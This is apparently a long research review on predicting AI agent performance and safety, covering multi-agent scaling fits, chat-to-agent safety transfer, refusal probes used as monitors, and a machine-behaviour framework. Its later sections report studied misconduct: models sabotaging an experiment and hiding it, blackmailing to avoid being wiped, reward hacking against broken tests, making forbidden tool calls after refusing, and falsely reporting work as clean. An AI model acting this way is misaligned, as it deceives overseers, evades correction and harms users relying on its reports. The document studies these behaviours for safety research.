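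The forecaster's personal guesses were therefore too low for Opus and too high for Codex. The fit with Gemini's scores also put the two models in the wrong order, while the original fit, which the forecaster had distrusted, put them in the right order. This shows how unreliable a capability estimate can be when it depends on a few scores that developers chose to publish, but a single forecast with two models can't show that the method is bad in general.

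METR's measurement was also imprecise. Its interval, from 6 to 98 hours, contains every guess for Opus mentioned here, including the poll's. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. For a model that solves nearly everything shorter, the estimate depends on a few long tasks whose human working times are mostly guesses.

Better measurements take a lot of researchers' time. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, apparently from METR's staff, timing people on even part of two task sets took several researcher-years. In May 2026, METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters can still calculate a time horizon for models stronger than Opus 4.6, but METR has no precise measurement to compare it with.

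## Scaling fits for systems of several agents

Forecasts based only on a model's capability leave out whatever the scaffold adds. Some researchers have instead looked for a law that covers the whole system, with inputs that include the model's capability, the number of agents, how they communicate and what the task requires. They study *multi-agent systems*, in which a scaffold runs several copies of a model, or several different models, and passes messages between them.

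### Early fits

*AgentMonitor* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an early result by Qian and colleagues, who found that the quality of a system's solutions followed a logistic curve as they added agents. Such a curve levels off but never falls, so it can't describe a system that gets worse with more agents. Chan and colleagues doubted that a single variable could describe the variety of systems people build, and trained a regression model on many features.

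One study designed five teams with roles such as coder, reviewer and tester, and filled each role with Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B or ChatGPT, so a team of four has $3^4 = 81$ versions. It collected 1,796 results on programming, general-knowledge and school mathematics problems, and used them to test a program trained to predict a team's score. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.89 when the training data included other results from the same team designs and tasks. It averaged 0.58 when the training data lacked a whole team design or a whole task.

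Many of the features were grades that another model gave to each agent's messages, so a team had to run before anyone could forecast its score. Running a tenth of the tasks gave a correlation of about 0.82, but that test covered only the teams whose scores the program had already predicted to within 0.05 from the full data.

### One agent against four kinds of team

The largest attempt at a scaling law is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a project of Google and MIT. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

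- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator, which is an agent that directs the others, hands out work to three agents over up to five rounds and combines the results.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

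Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations. A revised version added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench with eight models each, bringing the total to 260. Prompts and tools were the same in every arrangement. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
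| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 5 | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Terminal-Bench | 2 | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 4 | 57 | 35 | 17 |

Teams helped a great deal on one benchmark, hurt badly on another and made little difference to the best score on the remaining four. The transcripts suggest that teams help when agents can usefully divide the work. A question about a merger can be split into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. Crafting a diorite wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking an inventory that every agent could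 already see, so only the third did necessary work.

The size of the gain on Finance Agent is less certain than its direction. Kim and colleagues say that they gave every arrangement the same computational budget, but according to their appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps and a centralised team 45 in total. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns per task and single agents 7.2, so part of the gain may come from doing more work.

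The study reports that independent teams "amplify errors" 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how much more often teams fail. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of 1.2.

### The equation

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 scores. In compact form it is

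$$P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 I^2 + \beta_3 \log(1+T) + \beta_4 \log(1+n) + \beta_5 B + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\gamma_j m_j + \sum_{k=1}^{9}\delta_k x_k + \varepsilon$$

$P$ is the system's score, $I$ the model's capability, $T$ the number of tools, $n$ the number of agents and $B$ the score of a single agent on the benchmark. The five $m_j$ are coordination measures:

- overhead, the extra turns a team takes compared with one agent;
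- messages per turn;
- redundancy, or how similar the agents' outputs are;
- efficiency, which is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns;
- the error amplification estimate.

The nine $x_k$ are products of two inputs, such as $B \times \log(1+n)$, and represent interactions.

The researchers standardised the inputs, so each coefficient gives the change in score when an input rises by one standard deviation. Capability has a coefficient of 0.126 and its square has one of zero, so over the range tested, scores rise in a straight line with capability. The coefficient of $B \times \log(1+n)$ is −0.236, which means that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. Setting the two terms that contain $\log(1+n)$ to zero gives the point at which more agents stop helping:

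$$0.040 - 0.236\,B = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \approx 0.17$$

That is 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. The calculation assumes that overhead, redundancy and the other measures stay constant as the number of agents changes, which is impossible in a real team. The 0.040 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

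The paper doesn't list the means and standard deviations of all the inputs, so a reader can't calculate a complete forecast from the coefficients. The capability term can be worked out, because the paper gives the mean of $I$ (57.5) and the value for each model, from which the standard deviation comes to about 9.2. $I$ is an index built from tests of the bare model, such as science questions, competition mathematics and short programming problems. GPT-5 nano has an index of 59 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 55. The capability term therefore puts nano ahead by

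$$0.126 \times \frac{59-55}{9.2} \approx 0.055$$

or 5 to 6 points, and the interaction terms are too small to reverse the order. As single agents on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, nano solved 1 and Sonnet 4.5 solved 15. On Terminal-Bench, nano solved 5 of 20 and Sonnet 12. The index ranks Sonnet so low partly because it scored 37 on a mathematics competition where nano scored 79.

Kim and colleagues recognised the problem and tried another measure of capability, each model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks. This measure correlated with the index at only 0.45, and it improved the fit. But the regression's data include these single-agent scores, so the improved equation partly predicts scores from themselves.

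### Twenty parameters and six benchmarks

Researchers usually check such a fit by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the equation to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest. With the capability index, the full equation had a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, compared with 0.360 for a version with only capability, tools and number of agents. The $R^2$ of the full equation varied by 0.17 from one fifth of the data to another, so a gain of 0.013 from sixteen more parameters is negligible. The full equation also has the worst value of the Akaike criterion (−236.3) among the four versions compared, although the paper claims it has the best. This criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better.

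Most of the coordination coefficients can't be interpreted. The paper treats the five measures as constants for each arrangement, and the arrangement also determines the number of agents. The equation therefore has seven terms, including the product of redundancy and the number of agents, that depend only on which of the five arrangements a system uses. Five arrangements can differ in at most four independent ways, so many different sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well. The efficiency measure is also flawed because it already includes the success rates that the equation is supposed to predict.

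The 260 points also contain less information about tasks than their number suggests, because tool count and single-agent baseline describe the benchmark, and there are only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the effects of tool count and of efficiency combined with tools were no longer significant.

They call saturation, the finding that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%, their most robust result. But its coefficient, the one for $B \times \log(1+n)$, passes neither of their statistical corrections (p = 0.105 and p = 0.084). The coefficient that passes both is the one for $B$ alone, which shows that systems score higher on benchmarks where single agents also score higher.

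The results on the two added benchmarks give some direct support for saturation. Kim and colleagues report that the 45% rule held in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Their published scores reproduce this figure (15 of 16) when each single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. The best of four noisy scores tends to be too high, which favours teams. The single-agent baseline is noisy too, so a model that happens to do badly alone on its 20 tasks falls below the threshold and then appears to improve in a team. When each single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule holds in 13 of the 16 combinations, including all eight on SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, GPT-5 nano solved one task alone and between five and seven in teams, which is probably more than luck.

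### New benchmarks and new models

Adding two benchmarks changed the equation considerably. The first version, which Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* summarises for the public, had a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.513. The coefficient for efficiency combined with tools changed from −0.330 in that version to −0.096 in the revised one. The revised paper's introduction still gives an $R^2$ of 0.89 for predicting benchmarks left out of the fit. This is surprisingly high, because predicting an unfamiliar benchmark ought to be harder than predicting random configurations from familiar ones. The revised analysis describes predicting absolute scores across benchmarks as a challenge.

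Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on three models released later, using BrowseComp-Plus. All three have a capability index of 75, slightly above the range of the fit, so the equation gives the same forecast for each. Scores are in percent.

| Arrangement | Forecast | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Independent | 41 | 35 | 40 | 36 |
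| Centralised | 48 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Decentralised | 50 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 56 | 39 | 44 | 40 |

The equation's average error was 7.7 points, worse than the 4.7 points from forecasting 43%, its intercept, for all fifteen systems. The constant forecast did better partly by coincidence, because earlier models had averaged only 32% as single agents on this benchmark.

The paper claims that the equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, and that its rankings hold up even where its absolute forecasts fail. The held-out configurations use the same models and benchmarks as the data used for fitting. For each of the three new models, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would be best, but it never was. The rank correlation between forecast and actual order was within 0.1 of zero for each model. This test covers only three models on one benchmark, but it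 is the only one in the paper that uses models outside the fitting data.

### Adding copies of one model

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, asked only how accuracy changes when a scaffold adds more copies of the same model. One to eight agents, each with its own personality, beliefs and expertise written into its prompt, take turns speaking for three rounds. Each agent reads everything said so far, and after the last round the first agent gives the answer. The agents have no tools. Most of the test questions come from six subjects of MMLU.

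Let $A(n)$ be the accuracy with $n$ agents. Li and colleagues call a system *sufficiently driven* if at least two team sizes do as well as one agent or better:

$$A(n_1) \ge A(1) \ \text{ and } \ A(n_2) \ge A(1) \quad \text{for some } n_1 \ne n_2,\ n_1, n_2 \ge 2$$

Systems built on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 never met this condition, and their accuracy only fell as the number of agents grew. Systems built on the 72- and 70-billion versions could meet it, and Li and colleagues describe their accuracy as an inverted U, rising until the team reaches its best size and then falling.

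The definition is a weak test. If the number of agents had no effect, the single agent would be equally likely to take any of the eight places in the ranking, so at least two teams would beat it six times out of eight. Li and colleagues asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so some team size will usually look best by luck. The large models didn't reliably benefit either. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59% with one agent to 25% with eight on formal logic, and from 94% to 75% on philosophy.

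The drops are often too large to be due to chance, and one transcript shows how they can happen. Three agents had to find every zero of a polynomial in arithmetic modulo 5, which means trying the numbers 0 to 4. They checked 0 and 1 correctly. One agent then tested 2 with the wrong polynomial, no agent noticed, and none tried 3 or 4. The team answered that 0 was the only zero, but 4 is also a zero.

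Adding agents also gives each one more text to read, so a long context could explain the decline. Li and colleagues tested this by adding filler to keep the total length the same at every team size. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They conclude that coordination causes the decline, but the drop from 73% to 65% is four answers out of 51. In the system behind the logistic curve, each agent saw only its neighbours' messages. This kept contexts short, which may be one reason its quality didn't fall.

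Li and colleagues found that only strong models can benefit from working with other agents, whereas Kim and colleagues found that weak models benefit most. Both could be right if a model needs some minimum ability to follow a discussion but stops needing the discussion when its ability is well above that minimum. Even the weakest models in Kim and colleagues' study are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. But the studies also used different tasks, and neither tested the whole range of models on the same tasks.

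### Where the inputs come from

A developer can read two inputs to the Google equation, the number of tools and the number of agents, from the scaffold's code. The capability index comes from tests of the bare model, while the single-agent baseline and the coordination measures require running agents. None of the inputs is a training quantity such as computation or test loss, and the researchers estimated every coefficient from agents' scores. A laboratory fits the scaling law for test loss to its own small training runs, but the capability coefficient in this equation averages over models that three companies trained in different ways. For the threshold for being sufficiently driven, the only evidence about scale is a comparison of two model sizes.

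A single capability number also fails when a team mixes models. Kim and colleagues tested seven centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus that combined a stronger model with a weaker one. Every team scored lower than one made up only of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. In the three pairs tested in both arrangements, teams scored 2 to 5 points higher when the stronger model filled the working roles than when it was the orchestrator. With 100 tasks per team, each of these differences could be chance. If they are real, a forecaster would need to know each model's role as well as its capability.

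## Whether safety behaviour seen in chat carries over to agents

Equations like Google's predict how well a system does its task. Developers also need to know what a system will do when it has an opportunity to cause harm. They usually test this in chat, where an evaluator sends the bare model a harmful request or a leading question and grades the reply. The same model may then be deployed as an agent that sends email, edits files and changes records. Its behaviour in chat could predict its behaviour as an agent less well than test scores predict agent scores, because a harmful act may depend on one unusual context.

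### Averages and rare contexts

Let $w_S(c)$ be the share of sessions in which a scaffold $S$ and its users put the model in situation $c$, and let $p_\theta(c)$ be the probability that the model does something harmful there. The overall rate of harm is

$$\text{rate}_S = \sum_c w_S(c)\,p_\theta(c)$$

Training determines $p_\theta$, while the scaffold and its users determine $w_S$. A benchmark score, like test loss, is an average, so it hardly changes if the model always fails in a situation that occurs in one session in 100,000.

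Suppose a situation comes up in one of every 100,000 sessions, and the model does something harmful in 55% of those sessions. A random sample of 10,000 ordinary sessions would have about a 90% chance of containing no example of the situation. A product with a million sessions a day would run into it about ten times a day, and the model would do harm in five or six of those sessions.

The 55% figure comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in simulated workplaces. In the relevant scenario, an agent doing research at an AI company reads in old messages that it objected to an experiment out of concern for the model in training, and that the project lead overruled it and restricted its posting rights. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of the 20. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised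 action in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200. Nobody knows how often anything like this scenario occurs.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might fail in a version that suited them better. A model with no failures in 20 runs could also have a true failure rate as high as 16%. Gemini voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs, and about as often in the rest (four of eight). The messages that set up the conflict were in the agent's workspace, and the agent opened them during the run. A chat test would have missed this behaviour unless the evaluator had thought of the whole situation in advance.

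### Small average effects on safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, is the best evidence that scaffolds change safety behaviour only a little. Gringras put the same questions to six leading models in four ways: directly, in a ReAct loop, with a second call in which the model criticises its own draft, and in a "map-reduce" scaffold. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers collected. Most of the excluded answers came from an older Gemini model that had replaced the intended one on some questions.

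The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Map-reduce lowered the figure to 68.6%, probably in part because most of the questions are multiple-choice and the parts that the model wrote for itself rarely included the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

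In a further experiment, five models answered 220 questions with and without a scaffold that passes the complete question to every call, and the question format was the same in each comparison. In multiple-choice form, 772 of 1,100 answers were correct or safe with the scaffold, and 772 were without it. In open-ended form, the counts were 837 with the scaffold and 843 without it. Changing the format shifted safety scores by 5 to 20 points, and removing the answer options raised the share of answers free of sycophancy from 34% to 53%. Part of the difference between formats may come from the grading, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model scored the open-ended ones.

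The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of independent answers from 49% to 32% and raised Llama 4's from 11% to 30%, while the average change over five models was 0.4 points. Instructions inside a scaffold also affected results. The BBQ benchmark contains questions about passages describing people from different social groups, and sometimes the right answer is that the passage doesn't say. The critic made models slightly better at those questions, but when the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up with a fixed number of calls, mild review instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points, while instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered it by 2 to 22 points, depending on the model.

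The four benchmarks (bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal) all consist of questions answered in text. The ReAct agents had only a calculator, a search over the prompt and a scratchpad, and they used a tool in about a quarter of their runs. No agent could send a message or change a record. Gringras notes that tests for scheming, deception and knowledge of dangerous weapons might also be sensitive to format, but did not include any. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that wrapping a question in extra model calls barely changes the average answer if every call still contains the question. It did not test how models behave when they can take harmful actions.

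### Safety training that consisted mostly of chats

Researchers at Anthropic have reported two cases in which safety training in chat failed to carry over to agents. One involves *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training set-up designed to produce reward hacking. It uses 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution fails, while a program that just returns the tests' expected outputs earns the reward.

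A model that learns to cheat on tests, a form of reward hacking, may become deceptive or harmful elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 that reward hacking can cause this. According to Gringras, they also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of safety training, did not prevent the misalignment once models moved from chat to agentic tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also cites evidence that such misbehaviour can survive later safety training.

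*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail behaviour that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models to a gap in their training data. In one test scenario, a model working as an agent with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the data meant to teach good conduct consisted of ordinary chats without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat.

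They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same dilemmas, and the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
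| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative about transfer from chat to agents. In those chats the user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice and never calls a tool. Training on them still made the model behave better as an agent, with 1/28 as much text as the larger set of agent dilemmas. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic has published for it, the misalignment rate was 19%.

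Chat training can change how an agent behaves, but whether it does depends on the content of the chats. Training on scenarios close to a test can improve the test result without fixing the model's behaviour elsewhere, which would mislead an evaluator who ran only that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

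Details that a scaffold usually controls also mattered. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as companies often do when they build products on a model. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety exercises, leaving the user's message unchanged. Misalignment as an agent fell faster during training than with the plain exercises, even though the tools were never useful for the request. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped.

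Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the blackmail came from missing safety training rather than from training for other skills. Part of their evidence is that misalignment kept falling during later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about what training on coding tasks does. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack. The two problems Anthropic found may therefore have different causes, and a developer who fixed one could still have the other.

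### The same request in chat and with tools

Blackmail and sabotage have no natural equivalent in chat, but harmful requests do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how models handle such requests in the two settings. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears once as plain chat and again with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade or retrieves a patient's record. A program marks a tool call as unsafe if it breaks any of 20 rules, for example by asking for protected data or omitting a required approval. The table shows how often each of five open models refused a harmful request in chat, and how often it made an unsafe call when given tools for a request it had refused in chat.

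| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, with safety reminders in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refuse equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals fail to carry over to agent tasks more than twice as often as Llama's. Chat refusal rates would therefore be a poor guide to how the models rank as agents. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

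Differences in prompt wording may explain some of the gap, because the versions with tools name the tools to use and the chat versions don't. A model without tools might also decline a request because it can't carry it out, which a grader could count as a refusal. The experiment also stopped after a single reply, and no tool ran.

Two other studies avoid the problem with wording. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each user's request identical and added only the role description, tool-use instructions and tool definitions of an agent scaffold. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for models that refuse in words and make the forbidden call anyway. Claude did this in 7.2% of the replies that contained a refusal, and the five other models did it in 34% to 53%. Explicit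 safety instructions lowered Claude's rate to 1.0%.

A scaffold can also make an agent refuse more. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 as agents with no step for thinking about safety and no explicit option to refuse, and neither model refused any harmful request. With both additions, they refused more than 90% of harmful requests and still completed 93% and 99% of harmless tasks, respectively. Some of the increase is unsurprising, since the original agents had no refusal action to choose. But the effect is far larger than the 0.8 points Gringras found for ReAct and for the critic. The difference is plausible because the safety step and refusal option changed which actions the agent could take.

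*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents are least safe at the beginning of a session. Adding ordinary task requests to the history before the harmful one improved safety by 17% on average, while adding only the agent's own earlier responses improved it by 8%. This is contrary to the general expectation that long contexts make models less reliable. Tests that always start in a fresh session will probably overestimate how often an agent complies with harmful requests later in a session.

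### Using a signal from chat to monitor an agent

Researchers who can read a model's internal states have another way to predict unsafe acts, which is to look for a warning sign inside the network before the model acts. A *probe* is a simple calculation that estimates some property from those states. One common probe for refusal starts from two sets of chat requests, harmful and benign. For each request, researchers record the network's state $h$ at one layer, a list of thousands of numbers, just before the reply begins. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction $r$, and any new request gets the score

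$$s = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

A high probe score means the model's internal state resembles those that harmful requests produce. Probes are usually judged by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect probe.

Pan and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction taken only from plain chat still works on agent inputs. They used 400 harmful requests, each paired with a benign rewrite of the same task, and kept 30% of the pairs for testing.

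| Input to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat with filler, about as long as the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent input with standard tool definitions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent input with the definitions as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |

Length explains little of the drop. The main cause is JSON, the nested format of labels and brackets that scaffolds usually use to describe tools. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text restored most of the signal, but replacing their words with nonsense while keeping the JSON did not. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate JSON with taking action. For Llama, a direction computed from agent inputs reached 0.834, better than the chat direction's 0.740 but below the 0.927 in chat.

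A drop from 0.927 to 0.740 can mean that the probe catches far fewer harmful requests. Suppose the scores of harmful and benign requests follow bell curves of equal width, and an operator sets the alarm to go off for 1% of benign requests. The probe would catch about 39% of harmful requests in chat and about 8% in the agent.

The chat direction still partly predicts what an agent will do. Gupta and colleagues computed one for each of their five models and found that a low score on it predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. In four of the five models, the score was lower with tools than in chat for the same harmful requests. They also computed a direction from the prompts with tools. It was similar to the chat direction in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma (cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.80, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but much less so in Command R (0.39)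 and Llama (0.21). A researcher would have to check each model before reusing its chat direction for agents.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues reset the score to its value in the matching chat. This stopped 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models no longer called any tool. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to have much more effect on whether a model calls a tool than on whether the call is safe. Llama's figures may not be comparable, because it made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts in this test but on 29% in the main experiment. In four of the five models, the direction also failed a standard check that it has little effect on ordinary replies, so it may represent more than refusal.

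Pan and colleagues used their finding to change the scaffold without changing the weights. Their safeguard, SafeKeep, first has the model judge whether each request is safe, with the tools described in plain text. It passes the request on with the standard tool definitions only if the model considers it safe. Across four models, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The method doesn't need access to the model's internal states, so it works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

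Both probe studies tested the signal on single inputs, just before the model responds. An agent may make a hundred calls in a run, and an operator would want to check all of them. False alarms compound over a run, as mistakes do. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless calls, and these errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless 100-call runs. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% per call would reduce that figure to 1%, but the probe would then miss even more of the harmful calls.

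## Machine behaviour as a science of deployed systems

A probe can only warn about what a model is about to do on one call. To predict what an animal will do, biologists usually watch it in its surroundings, and some researchers want to study AI systems the same way. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) gave this programme its name. The article predates language-model agents, and its examples are trading programs, driverless cars and social media algorithms.

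### The programme of 2019

Rahwan and colleagues observed that the people who study AI systems are mostly the people who build them. Builders usually use benchmarks to measure whether a system does its intended job. Rahwan and colleagues called for wider measurements, such as how a system behaves in different environments and how it changes the people who use it. Reading the program can't replace these measurements, because companies often keep it secret, and even when they publish it, it may be impossible to predict the output from the code.

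The article borrows its framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen asked four questions about any behaviour, and Rahwan and colleagues adapt them to machines:

- **Mechanism:** what triggers the behaviour, and how does the system produce it? A driverless car's lane changes depend on its driving algorithm and also on how well its sensors detect objects.
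- **Development:** how did the system acquire the behaviour? The sources include design choices, training data, the system's own experience and updates after release.
- **Function:** what does the behaviour do for the people who build or use the system, and does that make it spread? Rival firms copy a trading strategy that makes money.
- **Evolution:** which earlier designs did the system inherit the behaviour from? Early choices in microprocessor design still influence computers today.

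The answers complement each other. A full explanation of a bird's song, for example, covers both what the bird learned and the history of its species.

Researchers can ask each question about a single machine, a group of machines, or machines and people together. When studying individual machines, they can compare one machine's behaviour under different conditions or several machines' behaviour under the same condition. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) extends the programme to language-model agents, on the ground that their behaviour rarely comes from the model alone.

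### Four questions about a false report of success

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checked its work with Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting faults. The agent's command kept only the lines of Biome's output containing the word "Checked", which left one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then told the user "All clean." Biome can print that line even when it also lists faults, and a later check found a formatting error.

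**Mechanism.** Two model outputs produced the false report: the filter, which kept the rest of Biome's output out of the context, and the words "All clean". A researcher with the weights could calculate how probable each output was and test whether "All clean" became less likely with the complete Biome output in the context. The researcher could also look inside the network for a difference between claims that the context supports and claims that it doesn't. Studying the weights is well suited to this question, but researchers need the contexts that the scaffold actually produces. With the same model, a scaffold that ran Biome itself and attached the full result to the report would have shown the user any faults.

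An agent can also wrongly report success when every check it ran passed. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. One agent running Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests for a program that lays out web pages, but the program gave the wrong size to floats, which are elements that text flows around. Only two public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. Writing more tests may not help, because an agent that has misread the specification will write tests that confirm its misreading.

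**Development.** Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, suggest that training may favour working code and answers that sound complete because honest reporting is harder to measure, but they didn't test this. Yang and colleagues cite a case that makes it plausible. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict the output of software tools began to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judging model without making its predictions more accurate.

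Researchers who study model weights can test the idea directly. A laboratory could train copies of one model with different rewards and measure false reports at each stage, much as researchers tracked when OLMo 2 began to speak of itself as an AI. But Rahwan and colleagues also count updates after release as development. A new system prompt that asks for shorter reports could change how often an agent mentions unfinished work without changing the weights.

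**Function.** False reporting can persist because it benefits someone, at least for a while. Cursor's training signals include whether a user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, so a false report would earn the same reward as a true one if the user believed it. Users react when they notice. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40% of user messages in the exchanges over such reports, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Whether a company gains or loses from the behaviour depends on how often its customers check the work and how easily they can switch to a competitor. Nobody can learn these two facts from the model's weights or the scaffold's code.

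**Evolution.** In the usual agent loop, the message that ends the run is also the report the user reads. If later scaffolds inherited this loop from earlier ones, agents may announce completion partly because of an old, convenient stopping rule. A researcher could test this by giving the same model a separate command for ending a run. Models may also inherit behaviour from earlier models. For example, Composer 2 may have inherited some reporting habits from Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from. Studies of weights could trace that inheritance, but explaining why developers kept the loop requires a history of the software and the companies.

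### Experiments on running agents

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, explain why a benchmark score can't settle such questions. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of an agent $\pi$, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be some property of its behaviour, such as whether it admits failure. If two agents have

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad\text{but}\quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

then the score does not *identify* the property. A behavioural test is a further measurement $B$, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever $\phi$ differs. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks. One admits that it failed the other 40, and the other claims to have completed all 100. Their scores are equal, but the share of failures they admit is 100% for one and 0% for the other.

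Real agents differ in how often they report gaps in their work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of the steps it failed and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

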